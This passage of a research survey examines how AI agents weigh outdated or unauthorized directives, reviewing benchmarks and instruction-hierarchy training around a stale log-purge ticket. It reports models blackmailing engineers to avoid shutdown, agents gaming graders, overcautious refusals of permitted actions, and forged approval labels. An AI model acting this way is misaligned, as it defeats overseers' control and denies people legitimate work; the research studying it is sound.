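| What the agent received | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
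|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, worded to include its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a general warning that memories may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim worded to include its source, with a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without a source, the notes in the two situations were identical, and the models acted equally often in both, as expected. The general warning reduced action in both situations by about half, but it did not make the agents better at recognizing which notes they could use. A company that tells its agents to "be careful with old tickets" may get a similar result.

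Stating the source in the note ("A third-party report says that the user's home city is...") reduced unauthorized actions from 48.3% to 19.4% for suggestions about preferences, but only from 58.9% to 54.0% for procedures. One possible reason is that a procedure still sounds like something to follow even when the reader knows it came from outside, whereas a stranger's suggestion plainly isn't the user's own preference.

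Correct labels worked much better than source wording, but the comparison slightly favors them. Only the agents that received labels were also told what each label allowed, so some of the improvement may come from that explanation. GPT-5.4 mini remained unreliable even with correct labels. When it received the label without the source wording, it acted in 33.1% of the cases where it had no authority to act.

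### Adding labels automatically

In practice, nobody would label every memory by hand. The researchers therefore tested a complete system:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro read each conversation and wrote the memories.
2. Qwen3.7-Max identified the message that each memory came from.
3. Ordinary code turned the sender of that message into a label, such as Authorized for the user.
4. Gemini carried out the later task with the labeled memories.

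The labels cut unauthorized actions from 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) to none, while successful authorized tasks barely changed, from 139 to 140 of 350. The researchers had used some of these cases to choose the models. In the 70 pairs they had set aside for a final test, unauthorized actions fell from 10 to none, and successes stayed at 20.

The low success rate of about 40% came from how Gemini saved and used details, not from the labels. In 94 of the 350 authorized cases, it had failed to save the necessary detail, which a label can't restore. Even when it had saved the detail, it often failed to use it correctly.

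The rule for assigning labels is too simple for a company's records. Everything that arrives through a tool is Unendorsed, so the purge ticket and the finance department's retention policy would have the same label. *When Memory Becomes Authority* allows for finer rules, such as a separate label for tools that an organization has approved. A company could use one to rank its policy library above its closed tickets. The labels also don't account for time. If the head of operations had ordered the purge in a message to the agent three years ago, the memory would be Authorized and would stay Authorized after finance changed its mind.

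### Changing only the source marker

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly agents respond to source labels when other evidence is available. In each of 450 tasks, an agent had to choose a tool and fill in its settings, and had enough reliable information to find the right answer. The researchers then added one more claim and labeled it either as trusted and current or as untrusted and external, changing nothing else.

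Some added claims supported the right answer, and others competed with it. For example, when a customer had asked to exchange an item, a competing claim was that the agent should cancel the order. Across five open-weight models, which anyone can download, changing the marker changed the agent's choice in 5.4% of cases with a competing claim and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one.

Liao and colleagues didn't test the reason for this difference, but the design suggests one. Before the researchers added anything, the agents chose wrongly only 6.7% of the time. A supporting claim therefore mostly repeated what the agents already had reason to believe, and trusting it made little difference. Their trust in a competing claim could decide the outcome because that claim offered a different answer.

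The agents partly discounted competing claims that they had been told not to trust, but these claims still led to some wrong choices. The researchers measured how strongly four models favored the right answer, using log-odds (a scale on which higher numbers mean greater confidence). An untrusted supporting claim had almost no effect, but an untrusted competing claim lowered the score by 1.10, compared with 2.08 for a trusted one. In the test of final choices, untrusted competing claims raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%, while trusted ones raised it to 12.2%.

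All of these agents had instructions about which sources they could rely on. Without those instructions, the error rate when competing claims were untrusted rose from 9.5% to 14.9%. Most of the difference came from Mistral-Small, whose error rate was 2.7% with the instructions and 20.8% without them. DeepSeek-V2-Lite did no better with them. A label and a clear rule about its meaning seem to work best together, but a company would have to test this on its own model.

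### Stale information that takes over when better information is missing

An agent can choose correctly while its context contains an untrusted claim that has no visible effect. Liao and colleagues looked for such hidden problems by removing one piece of reliable evidence at a time. In a baggage task, the user had just authorized two bags, while an old preference said four. With both in its context, Qwen3-4B chose two. It chose four when the researchers removed the user's current authorization, and went back to two when they also removed the old preference.

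This pattern appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons with four models. The tasks deliberately mixed good and bad evidence, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often it happens at work. But the baggage case shows how an old record can seem harmless in a test and cause trouble later. An agent that has both the purge ticket and the retention policy may keep the logs every time. If a later search returns only the ticket, nothing in the agent's context would prevent the deletion. A company should therefore test its agents both with and without the newer policy.

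### Several pages with one origin

Source labels can be accurate for each page and still mislead if several pages were copied from the same original. In the earlier calculation, four copies of the purge order could look like four confirmations. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models make this mistake.

The researchers wrote 100 scenarios about invented subjects, each with five web pages. In one scenario, every page says that the town of Veramoor was founded in 1204, but their citations all lead back to a single anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. The researchers call it "citation laundering" when a model presents such a claim as an established fact. For 96 scenarios, they also wrote a version in which at least two independent original records supported the claim.

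Seven of the 12 models laundered between 29% and 96% of the weak claims. The other five, GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models, laundered 0% to 5% and still accepted 79% to 100% of the well-supported ones. When one of the pages carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from one unsupported source, all 12 models laundered at most 4%. The models could use a warning about the source, but many didn't recognize the weak sourcing without one.

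Two of the five careful models reacted mainly to the forum author's admission. In a further test, Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style. The two versions differed only in two citations, which determined whether the pages had one origin or two independent ones. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Weak claims laundered in the first test | Neutral pages, one origin: called established | Neutral pages, two origins: called established |
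|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 4% | 93% |
| o3 | 5% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% |

Only the first three models in the table clearly changed their answers when the citations changed. Sonnet and Haiku had looked just as careful in the first test, but they accepted most of the claims with a single origin once the text no longer sounded doubtful. Newer models may do better.

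The neutral pages resemble company records more closely. The purge ticket reads like an ordinary order, as would an onboarding guide or a checklist that repeated it, and none of them would include a note that the writer was guessing. The match is imperfect because the scenarios concerned facts, and a model might be more careful about copied orders than about the founding date of a town.

### Passing on a judgment about a source

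Agents often divide work, with one reading the records and another acting on its summary. Jiao and colleagues found that a correct judgment about a source can be lost in this handoff. GPT-4o recognized the weak or circular sourcing in 97 of 100 scenarios when asked directly. But when it answered from its own written summary, without the pages, it called the claim established in 76 of 100. That number fell to 3 when the researchers attached GPT-4o's own label for the sourcing to the summary.

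The method depends on a good first judgment. GPT-4o mini recognized only 23 of the 100 weak claims as weak, so it still called 73 of them established after adding its own labels. When Claude Opus supplied the labels, four cheaper models called none of the weak claims established in 400 answers and accepted the well-supported claims in all 384 answers.

The format hardly mattered, since a fixed English sentence worked as well as a machine-readable field. When the researchers instead had the summarizing model explain in its own words how well the evidence supported the claim, the summaries added unnecessary doubts. As a result, the cheaper models accepted only 344 of the 384 good claims, though they still rejected every weak one.

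This result helps explain why source wording had so little effect in AuthMem-Bench. "A third-party report says" only describes the source, so the agent has to work out what it may do based on the report. The more effective labels stated that conclusion directly. An agent that summarizes the purge ticket for another agent should therefore include a line such as "not confirmed, do not delete anything on this basis", along with the ticket's author and date.

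### What a directive's record should contain

None of these labels would show whether an old directive is still in force. For that, an agent needs provenance metadata, which is data attached to a record about its origin and history. Seven fields would cover most of what the earlier sections found an agent needs to know:

- **Author:** the person who issued the directive, so that the agent can trace it and perhaps ask about it.
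- **Role:** the job that person held at the time, which shows whether they had the authority and who has it now.
- **Scope:** the systems, tasks and conditions that the directive covers.
- **Date:** when the author issued it.
- **Last confirmation:** who last confirmed that it still applied, and when.
- **Expiry:** when it lapses unless somebody renews it.
- **Replacement:** the newer directive that overrides it, in whole or in part.

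The record for the purge ticket might look like this if someone in the company completed it. The details are invented. In this example, the operations manager wrote the ticket and finance later changed the rule.

| Field | In the ticket today | In the completed record |
|---|---|---|
| Author | "Former user" and an account number | Former operations manager, left in 2025 |
| Role | Missing | Operations manager; the head of infrastructure now has this responsibility |
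| Scope | "The log directory" | Payment and debugging logs on the payment server |
| Date | November 20, 2023 | November 20, 2023 |
| Last confirmation | Missing | None |
| Expiry | Missing | None set |
| Replacement | Missing | Finance's 2025 retention policy, for payment logs only: keep for twelve months |

The last field settles what to do about the payment logs. A smaller question remains about the debugging logs, which finance's policy doesn't cover. The agent could ask the head of infrastructure, who is identified in the record, whether the company still wants to purge them.

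The fields also provide inputs to the decision rule. Author and role help to estimate *a*, the probability that the directive was originally valid. Suppose confirming the author's role raises *a* from 0.8 to 0.95. With a half-life of two years and no confirmation for three years, the probability that the purge order is in force rises only from 0.283 to 0.336, and the agent should still leave the logs alone. If the right person had also confirmed the order six months ago, the probability would be about 0.80, which is high enough to make asking worthwhile but below the 0.98 needed to delete anything without asking. A valid replacement reduces the probability to zero for whatever it covers.

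Filling in seven fields for every line of every wiki would take too long, and people would soon stop doing it properly. Software can fill in the author and date from the wiki's or ticket system's own history, and perhaps the role from the staff directory. A person has to fill in scope, confirmation and replacement. It makes sense to start with permissions for irreversible actions, since mistakes about those do the most harm. The ban on daytime restarts could wait, because an agent should normally obey it even if it has probably lapsed. If the company does complete a record for the ban, an eighth field for its purpose would help people judge later whether the reason still holds.

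### Two systems that keep source information

Kirchdorfer and colleagues designed a memory, shared by all of a company's agents, that holds some of these fields. Their software breaks policies and procedures into single rules, which they call process atoms. Each has a name, a link to the source document, the conditions for applying it, the required action and its purpose. Tags show which department, process or type of document it concerns. A program compares each proposed rule with the existing ones to find duplicates and conflicts, and a human expert approves any change.

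One experiment used an agent that handled purchase requests for an imaginary company. Each model tried 10 scenarios four times each, and the scenarios were based on 11 rules spread across several documents.

| What the agent could use | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company documents | 30% | 30% |
| Passages from an ordinary document search | 70% | 80% |
| The shared memory of rules | 88% | 95% |

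The percentages show how often the agent did what the company's rules required. Ordinary search missed rules that applied to everything. In one scenario, an employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost center (the budget that pays for them). The search didn't find the rule requiring one on every request because the finance policy containing it didn't mention notebooks. The shared memory found it because the rule's conditions covered all purchase requests.

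The remaining errors were mostly refusals of requests that the rules allowed. The software had extracted one rule with overly broad conditions, so the agent applied it to requests it didn't cover. A mistake in the scope field can cause errors even when the source link is correct.

The test included no rules that had changed, so it can't show how the system handles stale ones. Kirchdorfer and colleagues want the memory to support ownership and updates, but the main fields they list for a rule don't include its date, last confirmation, expiry or replacement. An agent could trace the purge order to its ticket and still not learn that nobody had confirmed it since.

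*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes software, developed at Lenovo, for finding out afterward which text influenced an agent. The software runs alongside the agent and doesn't need access to the model's internals. For each sentence the agent writes, it searches every document the agent had for the passage closest in meaning. It records the type of source, its exact origin and a confidence score, and attributes any remaining text to the model's own knowledge. In one demonstration, a user could click on a sentence connected with a destructive command and trace it to the web page that had prompted it. After a wrongful purge, a company could use the same method to find the ticket that led to it and correct the ticket before another agent read it.

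In a small test on answers to 10 Chinese questions, the software identified the right type of source for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which model had written them. In longer sessions assembled from the same material, the average was 55% to 63%. This accuracy may be enough to suggest where an investigator should look first, but not to prove which record caused an action.

Hou and colleagues also use the results to shorten an agent's context. If no sentence has drawn on a document for two turns, the software marks it as "drifted" and can replace it with a summary of one or two sentences. In 10 test sessions, it never marked the wrong document, but it caught only 30% of the ones it should have. A document can still apply after the agent has stopped using it. A wiki page with the restart ban might go unused for most of a job and become crucial when the agent is about to restart the server.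 The software never shortens the user's own messages or saved memories automatically, but it can shorten a rule that the agent read on a wiki.

### Wrong labels

An agent that relies on labels will also rely on wrong ones. Jiao and colleagues deliberately used a weak model to label the sources in their 100 scenarios, and it wrongly marked 41 of the weak claims as having independent support. Four other models then answered using those labels. They called the claim established in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong label and in none of the 236 with a correct one. These models didn't have the pages, so they couldn't judge the claims themselves, and the label effectively replaced their judgment.

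Automatic labels can be quite accurate. In AuthMem-Bench's complete system, 98.7% of 4,453 labels agreed with those of a second model used as the reference. Of the rest, 26 gave a memory too much authority and 30 gave it too little. At that rate, a company with 100,000 saved memories would have nearly 600 with too much authority. A person could check the labels on memories that permit deletions or payments, which would probably be far fewer.

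Labels that are too strict also do harm. In one condition, the researchers marked every memory as Unendorsed. Unauthorized and authorized actions both fell to 5.1%, because the agents had almost entirely stopped using their memory.

### Missing labels

Most company records have no labels of this kind, so an organization has to decide what its agents should assume until labels are added. Agents that treat every unlabeled record as Unendorsed will stop doing much of their legitimate work, as the agents in that test did, while agents that treat unlabeled records as authorized will act on notes that nobody approved. It would be better for agents to treat the source as unknown and decide based on the possible harm, as in the decision rule.

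Missing links between records are harder to deal with. Every page in LaunderBench showed which other pages it cited, and Jiao and colleagues didn't test what happens without citations. People who write onboarding guides seldom note which ticket a line came from. Software can compare wording and dates to guess which text came first, but two people may have written the same short sentence independently, so the agent would have only an estimate of where the text came from.

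### Forged labels

Anyone who can edit a record can write "approved by operations" in it. The experiments provide little evidence about how agents would handle a forged approval. AuthMem-Bench assumes that an attacker can't change the information about who sent each message. Liao and colleagues used markers that were ordinary text in the prompt, and the models responded to them without proof that they were genuine.

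Like a confirmation date, a label should come from a system that the record's author can't edit. AuthMem-Bench partly does this, because code assigns the label based on who sent the original message, regardless of any claims in its text. But a model first has to decide which message a memory came from, and the researchers didn't test whether misleading text could make it choose the wrong one. For written rules, a company could store confirmations in a register where only a rule's owner can change its entry. The agent's software would look up the entry and attach it to the page, and the agent would ignore any claims of approval in the page itself.

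Few systems seem to offer strong protection of this kind. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, which reviewed 71 works, found little reporting of records that reveal tampering or carry proof of their origin. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tested the whole chain from evidence to the action that depended on it. The reviewers chose their material by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed some systems.

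Even a register that nobody can forge depends on people to keep it current. When finance adopts its retention policy, someone has to record that it replaces the purge order, but nobody in finance has heard of the ticket. The conflict check that Kirchdorfer and colleagues propose would compare the new policy with existing rules about the same logs, so it could catch this if both rules were in the shared memory. If the ticket had never been added, its replacement field would stay empty, and an agent could wrongly conclude that the order still stood.

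## Training agents to defer to the right degree

Labels and dates help only if an agent uses them well, which depends largely on its training. AI developers already train models to rank instructions by source. The closest work on outdated information covers facts that change, such as a user's address, rather than instructions that expire.

### Training models to rank their sources

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, introduced this kind of training at OpenAI. They argued that models were easy to manipulate because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. To change this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which means that they trained the finished model further on new examples. The examples were of two kinds:

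- **Compatible instructions:** The researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and placed the parts in messages of different rank. They trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the top.
- **Conflicting instructions:** They trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed.

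The trained model resisted manipulation much better, including some kinds that the training data didn't cover. But the researchers trained it to ignore every instruction in a web page or other tool output. An agent that learned this perfectly would ignore both the purge ticket and the finance department's retention policy, since both reach it through a tool. Wallace and colleagues described this as something to refine, and OpenAI's current rules let tool output carry implied authority.

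Later datasets made the conflicts harder and more varied. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behavior that earns a model a high score on its tasks. Each task has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as to include the word "kiwi" in every response. A second model writes a lower-ranking message to make the first model break that instruction, and a short program checks whether the first model followed it.

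In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) added conflicts in which two messages set entirely different tasks, a type they found missing from two existing datasets. In one example, the system message tells the model to put the user's text inside tags, and the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response puts tags around the user's text without obeying it.

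Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model on five levels of instructions, from the platform's rules down to tool output. Their method trains the model to prefer the correct response more strongly when two conflicting instructions are further apart in rank, and when the higher one is near the top.

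| Training | Obeying the higher-ranking instruction | Effect on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged over 16 tests | Win rate against an older model in ordinary chats fell from 71% to 66% |
| Bolliger and Jäger, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% to 83.8% | Refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.4% to 5.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | Up 34.3 points | Average on eight tests without conflicts rose by 1.7 points |
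| Chen and colleagues, Gemma 4 12B | Up 19.4 points | The same average fell by 1.1 points |

The rows use different tests, so their gains aren't comparable with each other.

### The cost of ignoring too much

The side effects are small partly because two of the three research groups trained against them. Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has said is not confidential, and a model that refuses them fails the task. When they left these examples out, the model resisted conflicting instructions slightly more often (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but its score for handling harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

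Bolliger and Jäger included 2,000 pairs in which the model should obey a harmless lower-ranking instruction. Even so, a model trained with a standard version of the method refused 12.0% of harmless requests, about twice the rate of a model trained with their own version. Chen and colleagues trained only on conflicts and found that in a few cases the model did better with a conflicting instruction than without one. They concluded that future training should also include examples without conflicts.

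An agent that ignores the restart ban because it came from a wiki is making the equivalent of a needless refusal. A test made up only of planted or outdated instructions would count that behavior as a success.

### Why rank doesn't show whether an instruction is current

A model can learn to rank sources by where text appears in its context, because markers separate the user's message from tool output. But the purge ticket and finance's policy have the same marker, so the agent has to choose between them by checking who wrote each one, when, and what it covers. This information is in the text or its metadata.

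Ranking also only determines which instruction to follow when instructions conflict. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the task into three stages: identify the instructions and their sources, resolve conflicts by rank, and carry out the result. An agent that has found only the purge ticket may have no conflict to resolve, so it could complete all three stages correctly without asking whether the company still wants the purge.

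A low-ranked source can still be reliable. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) points out that search results and program output are often more accurate than the user or the model's own knowledge. It suggests that models may need ways to recognize different kinds of trust as well as different levels. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) similarly distinguishes a permission checker that the system has told an assistant to obey from a document that merely claims authority.

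A company could try to express such differences by giving every record its own rank. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 853 tasks with up to 12 priority levels, marking each instruction's priority with a number in the prompt. They suggest that software could set these numbers from verified information such as the sender's role or the file's location. To pass a task, a model had to satisfy every applicable instruction. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported scores above 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

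The models were also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. When Zhang and colleagues changed the numbers slightly but kept their order, five of the six models had a different pass-or-fail result in at least 8% of cases. Newer models may do better, but ranking instructions accurately by number still wouldn't be enough, because an order from the chief executive would keep its high number after it lapsed unless a person or software lowered it.

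### Training on facts that change

In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) trained a model to track changed facts. The model reads a conversation one session at a time and rewrites a short set of notes after each session. It can't reread earlier sessions, so it has to answer the final question from its notes.

Even GPT-5.4, a strong model, correctly answered only 77% of 78 questions about facts that had changed when it had just its notes, compared with 92% when it had the whole conversation. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, fell from 68% to 28% on 25 questions when the conversations grew from about 2 sessions to 48. It stayed at 28% when Patel increased the space for notes in proportion to the length of the conversations.

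Patel generated 2,000 artificial histories of six to eight sessions each to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. In one history, the user settles in Chicago in the first session and mentions a move to Atlanta in the fourth, with unrelated topics in between. The agent earns a point if it names Atlanta at the end. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones.

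The model's average reward on the artificial histories rose from 0.66 to 0.97. Training then stopped because nearly every attempt succeeded, which left the method no differences between attempts to learn from. On the 78 questions, which the model hadn't seen, accuracy rose from 9.0% (7 correct answers) to 16.7% (13). The gain is promising but uncertain, since it rests on so few answers and a single training run. Patel expects longer histories with less obvious changes to improve accuracy further.

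Two features of the design make it unsuitable for old directives without changes. In every history, a later statement replaces an earlier one, so a model could earn full reward by always keeping the latest value, without learning that a ten-year-old ban can still be sound or that an intern's note can't replace finance's policy. The training also gave zero points both for an outdated answer and for no answer, but for the payment logs, acting on old information is far worse than doing nothing. Patel's software can subtract points for outdated answers, but the reported training runs didn't use this option.

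### A proposal: cases that differ in one detail

Training for calibrated deference, which means following, checking or setting aside directives according to their real chance of being in force and the cost of error, could use pairs of cases that are identical except for one relevant detail. This is a proposal, not a description of existing training. Three kinds of pair would cover much of what matters:

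- **Author:** In one version, the operations manager wrote the purge ticket. In the other, a contractor with no authority over the logs wrote it.
- **Date:** In one version, someone with authority last confirmed the order six months ago. In the other, nobody has confirmed it for three years.
- **Replacement:** In one version, a newer policy covers payment logs. In the other, the newer policy covers only customer emails, so it doesn't affect the ticket.

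Agents can be trained on pairs of scenarios that differ in only one detail, such as a date. When the two scenarios have different right answers, a fixed habit such as "never follow tickets" can't produce both. Some pairs should have the same right answer, so that the agent doesn't learn that every change in a date matters.

The table applies this to the date pair, using the earlier probabilities and losses for a ticket known to come from the operations manager. It adds a third version in which a complete backup lowers the loss for a wrongful purge from 100 to 3.

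| Version | Chance the order is in force | Cost of purging | Cost of leaving the logs | Cost of asking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed six months ago | 80% | 20 | 4.0 | 2 | Ask |
| Unconfirmed for three years | 34% | 66 | 1.7 | 2 | Leave the logs |
| Confirmed six months ago, with a backup | 80% | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2 | Purge |

The third version is important because if purging were never right in training, the agent would learn to avoid purging instead of learning to weigh the evidence.

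To score the agent, developers could build a simulated company and decide in advance, for each copy of a case, whether the company still wants the order followed. It would still want this in about 340 of 1,000 copies of the unconfirmed version. Developers would penalize the agent in each copy by the actual loss its choice causes. Over many copies, the agent should learn which action has the lowest average penalty without ever seeing the probabilities.

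Each question already carries a penalty of 2, so adding another could distort the result. If the total were 5, the agent would do better to leave the logs alone even when the operations manager had recently confirmed the purge. It makes more sense to add a penalty only for needless questions, such as those that a search of the policy library would have answered or whose answers couldn't change what the agent does. The base penalty could also rise with each question in a session, to allow for fatigue.

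The reward for telling the two dated versions apart is small, however. Across 1,000 copies of each, an agent that always asks would receive penalties totaling 4,000, while one that chooses correctly would receive about 3,700. Developers would need many examples, or pairs with larger differences in penalty, to teach the distinction reliably.

### How such training could go wrong

If the older directive were nearly always the wrong one to follow in training, an agent could learn to ignore old directives. Including equal numbers of valid and lapsed old directives would prevent that, but could teach the agent that half of all old directives have lapsed, which may be wrong for its company. A better design would vary the proportion of lapsed directives between simulated companies and give the agent some evidence of that proportion, such as the results of a recent review.

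An agent could also learn to defer to instructions that sound official, whether or not they have authority. Hu and Ramachandran found that giving a stale note an official-sounding source made four models 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to follow it. Bolliger and Jäger saw a similar problem when they trained a model on three levels instead of five. The model handled many conflicts involving the platform's rules well, apparently because it recognized their typical wording. It chose correctly only 51.1% of the time on conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's saved settings, which have no typical wording.

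Training cases should include an informal message from someone with the authority to give the instruction, and a page headed "official policy" whose edit history shows that an intern wrote it.

A third danger is that the agent learns only to satisfy the grader's criteria. If the grader reads only the final reply and rewards any mention of the ticket's age, the agent could mention it and purge the logs anyway. Claude Code did something similar when it reported conflicts with outdated files but still followed the files. The grader should check what happened to the simulated logs and whom the agent contacted.

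If the grader treats any approval as permission, the agent learns to ask whoever is most likely to agree. For example, an employee who wants disk space will probably approve a purge of old records, while finance will not. The grader should base the penalty on what the company wanted, even if someone approved the action.

Guo and colleagues reduced the risk of such shortcuts by using only tasks that a program could grade objectively. Decisions about old directives are harder to grade this way, because whether a directive still holds is often a matter of judgment. Developers can decide the answer in a simulated company, but the agent may then learn the developers' assumptions about costs and authority, which might not match a real employer's.

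### Carrying over to new situations

An agent that handles a thousand artificial purge tickets well may still mishandle a real one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a different kind of misbehavior. In earlier tests at Anthropic, models in fictional dilemmas had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training the models on similar dilemmas improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits of their behavior.

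Training on good responses worked better when the responses included the reasons behind them. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses alone reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, while adding the ethical reasoning to the same responses reduced it to 3%. The researchers also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. About 3 million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

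Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training a model on texts discussing the rules for its behavior can change what it learns from later fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which rules the texts had discussed.

These results suggest adding explanations to the paired cases about old instructions. For example, a new employee might ask whether to follow a three-year-old note about deleting logs. The model would explain why the note may no longer apply, what it would look up, and why finance is the right department to ask. Other documents could explain why organizations forget to cancel instructions and why an unexplained safety rule may still matter. These studies didn't test whether this would help, because they looked at blackmail, which is plainly wrong, while following an old ticket often isn't.

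Some training does carry over widely. After the exercises with tags and capital letters, which look nothing like office work, Qwen3.5-9B also did better on realistic tasks. In one, a project's README contained a command to install some software. The original model tried to run the command, while the trained model summarized the project and asked before running it.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that training agents to use no more access than a task requires made no statistically detectable difference on an outside test with neutral prompts. The trained model did worse than the untrained one on some kinds of task. A lack of variety in the training tasks may be partly responsible.

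Ranking may carry over more easily because its markers look the same in every task. The signs that an order has lapsed vary much more, from a disbanded team to a new policy that never mentions the order. Training on old directives would therefore probably need examples covering many kinds of organization, record and change.

### Training, prompts and software

A company that uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but it can write instructions in the prompt. These take effect immediately and can include local facts, such as which department decides how long to keep logs. Adding a single sentence that gave existing code precedence changed which source the coding agents followed.

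Prompts are less dependable for general habits. Wallace and colleagues found that their training gave far better protection than a system message explaining the ranking of sources. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites another test in which stating the ranking in the prompt helped little.

*MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents on realistic tasks, found that instructions about when to ask were among the kinds that models broke most often. But models varied widely, and GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of these instructions.

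Where a company puts the current documentation also matters. In the calendar experiments by Xu and colleagues, experienced agents succeeded in 99% of tasks when it was in the user's request, but in only 54% to 55% when it was in the system prompt or the tool's description. A company's software could therefore add the current retention rule to any request that involves deleting files, instead of relying on a general instruction to check for one.

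Enforcing a rule in software is the most reliable option when someone can state the rule exactly. A block on deleting payment logs works even if the agent has misread every record. But software can't handle cases its designers didn't foresee, such as an outage during a restart ban.

Adding software also helps less when the model is already well trained. Guo and colleagues tried several additions, such as repeating the main instruction or having a second model rewrite the answer. Some helped the original GPT-5 mini, but they gave the trained version little extra protection and reduced its other abilities more.

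Human testers who were trying to cause failures got the original model to break its instructions in 36.2% of tasks and the trained one in 11.7%. When a second copy of the model also checked each answer, the rate fell to 7.1%. To catch an honest but outdated purge ticket, however, the second copy would also need access to finance's policy.

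## Measuring whether deference is calibrated

A developer who has trained an agent on old directives can't tell from a single success rate whether the training worked, because an agent with a fixed habit can get the same score as one with good judgment.

### Why one success score misleads

Suppose a company has 100 directives, of which 80 are still valid and 20 have lapsed. An agent that follows all of them is right 80 times. An agent that judges each one, and is right about 64 of the valid directives and 16 of the lapsed ones, is also right 80 times. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on valid and lapsed directives, is 50% for the first agent (100% and 0%) and 80% for the second (80% on both). An agent that ignores every directive also gets 50% (0% and 100%).

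*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found the same problem in a test of when agents should ask before acting. Three students labeled 156 short scenarios. A rule that only searched for certain words and phrases agreed with their labels on 69.1% of the scenarios, more often than eight of ten AI models did. But the test also included 48 pairs of scenarios that were identical except for one feature, such as whether a deletion could be undone. The rule's answer changed in only 9 of these pairs (19%), while the models responded to the change in 46% to 71%. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show how little the agreement score proves.

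Balanced accuracy is also flawed, because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose all 100 directives were like the purge order, where wrongly following means a loss of 100, wrongly ignoring a loss of 5, and asking a loss of 2. The agent that judges each one would lose 480, one that ignored them all would lose 400, and one that always asked would lose 200. If they were all like the restart ban, the same good judge would lose 1,608, and an agent that always obeyed would lose 40. A test should therefore report total loss as well as accuracy.

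### Five measures

An agent can follow a directive, set it aside or check it. Afterward, it can report a problem or help fix it. Five measures cover these steps.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Following lapsed directives | Share of lapsed directives the agent acts on without checking |
| Ignoring valid directives | Share of in-force directives the agent sets aside without checking |
| Checking when it pays | Share of worthwhile checks the agent makes and, separately, share of its checks that were needless |
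| Reporting conflicts | Share of the conflicts it meets that it reports before acting |
| Repairing the record | Share of confirmed errors for which it proposes a correct fix to the record's owner |

An agent that asks about everything scores zero, the best possible result, on the first two measures, so the third has to count needless questions. The fourth includes the words "before acting" because Claude Code reported nearly every conflict with an outdated file but usually followed the file anyway. On the last measure, an agent should lose credit for "repairing" a valid rule.

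*CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, describes good reporting in a case about employee leave, where the agent finds an outdated policy page and a remembered exception for another employee. The agent should set the old page aside, cite the approved policy, refer the exception request to a person, and record why it did so.

All these rates should cover only directives the agent saw. An agent that never opened the purge ticket hasn't shown any judgment about it, just as a memory system that drops a claim hasn't shown that it tracks the claim's source.

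The first two measures can point in opposite directions. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gave models 106 descriptions of pending workplace actions and asked whether to proceed or hold. Across 30 model configurations, the models held 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed and allowed 1.0% of those they should have held. All 30 blocked a credit-limit increase even though signed fairness checks had already cleared it. In *DelegationBench*, by contrast, most models erred more often by acting too readily than by holding back too much. The scenarios probably explain much of the difference. Those in *SteerBench-Work* included evidence that resolved the risk, while those in *DelegationBench* often left it unclear whether the user had given permission.

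### Scoring stated probabilities

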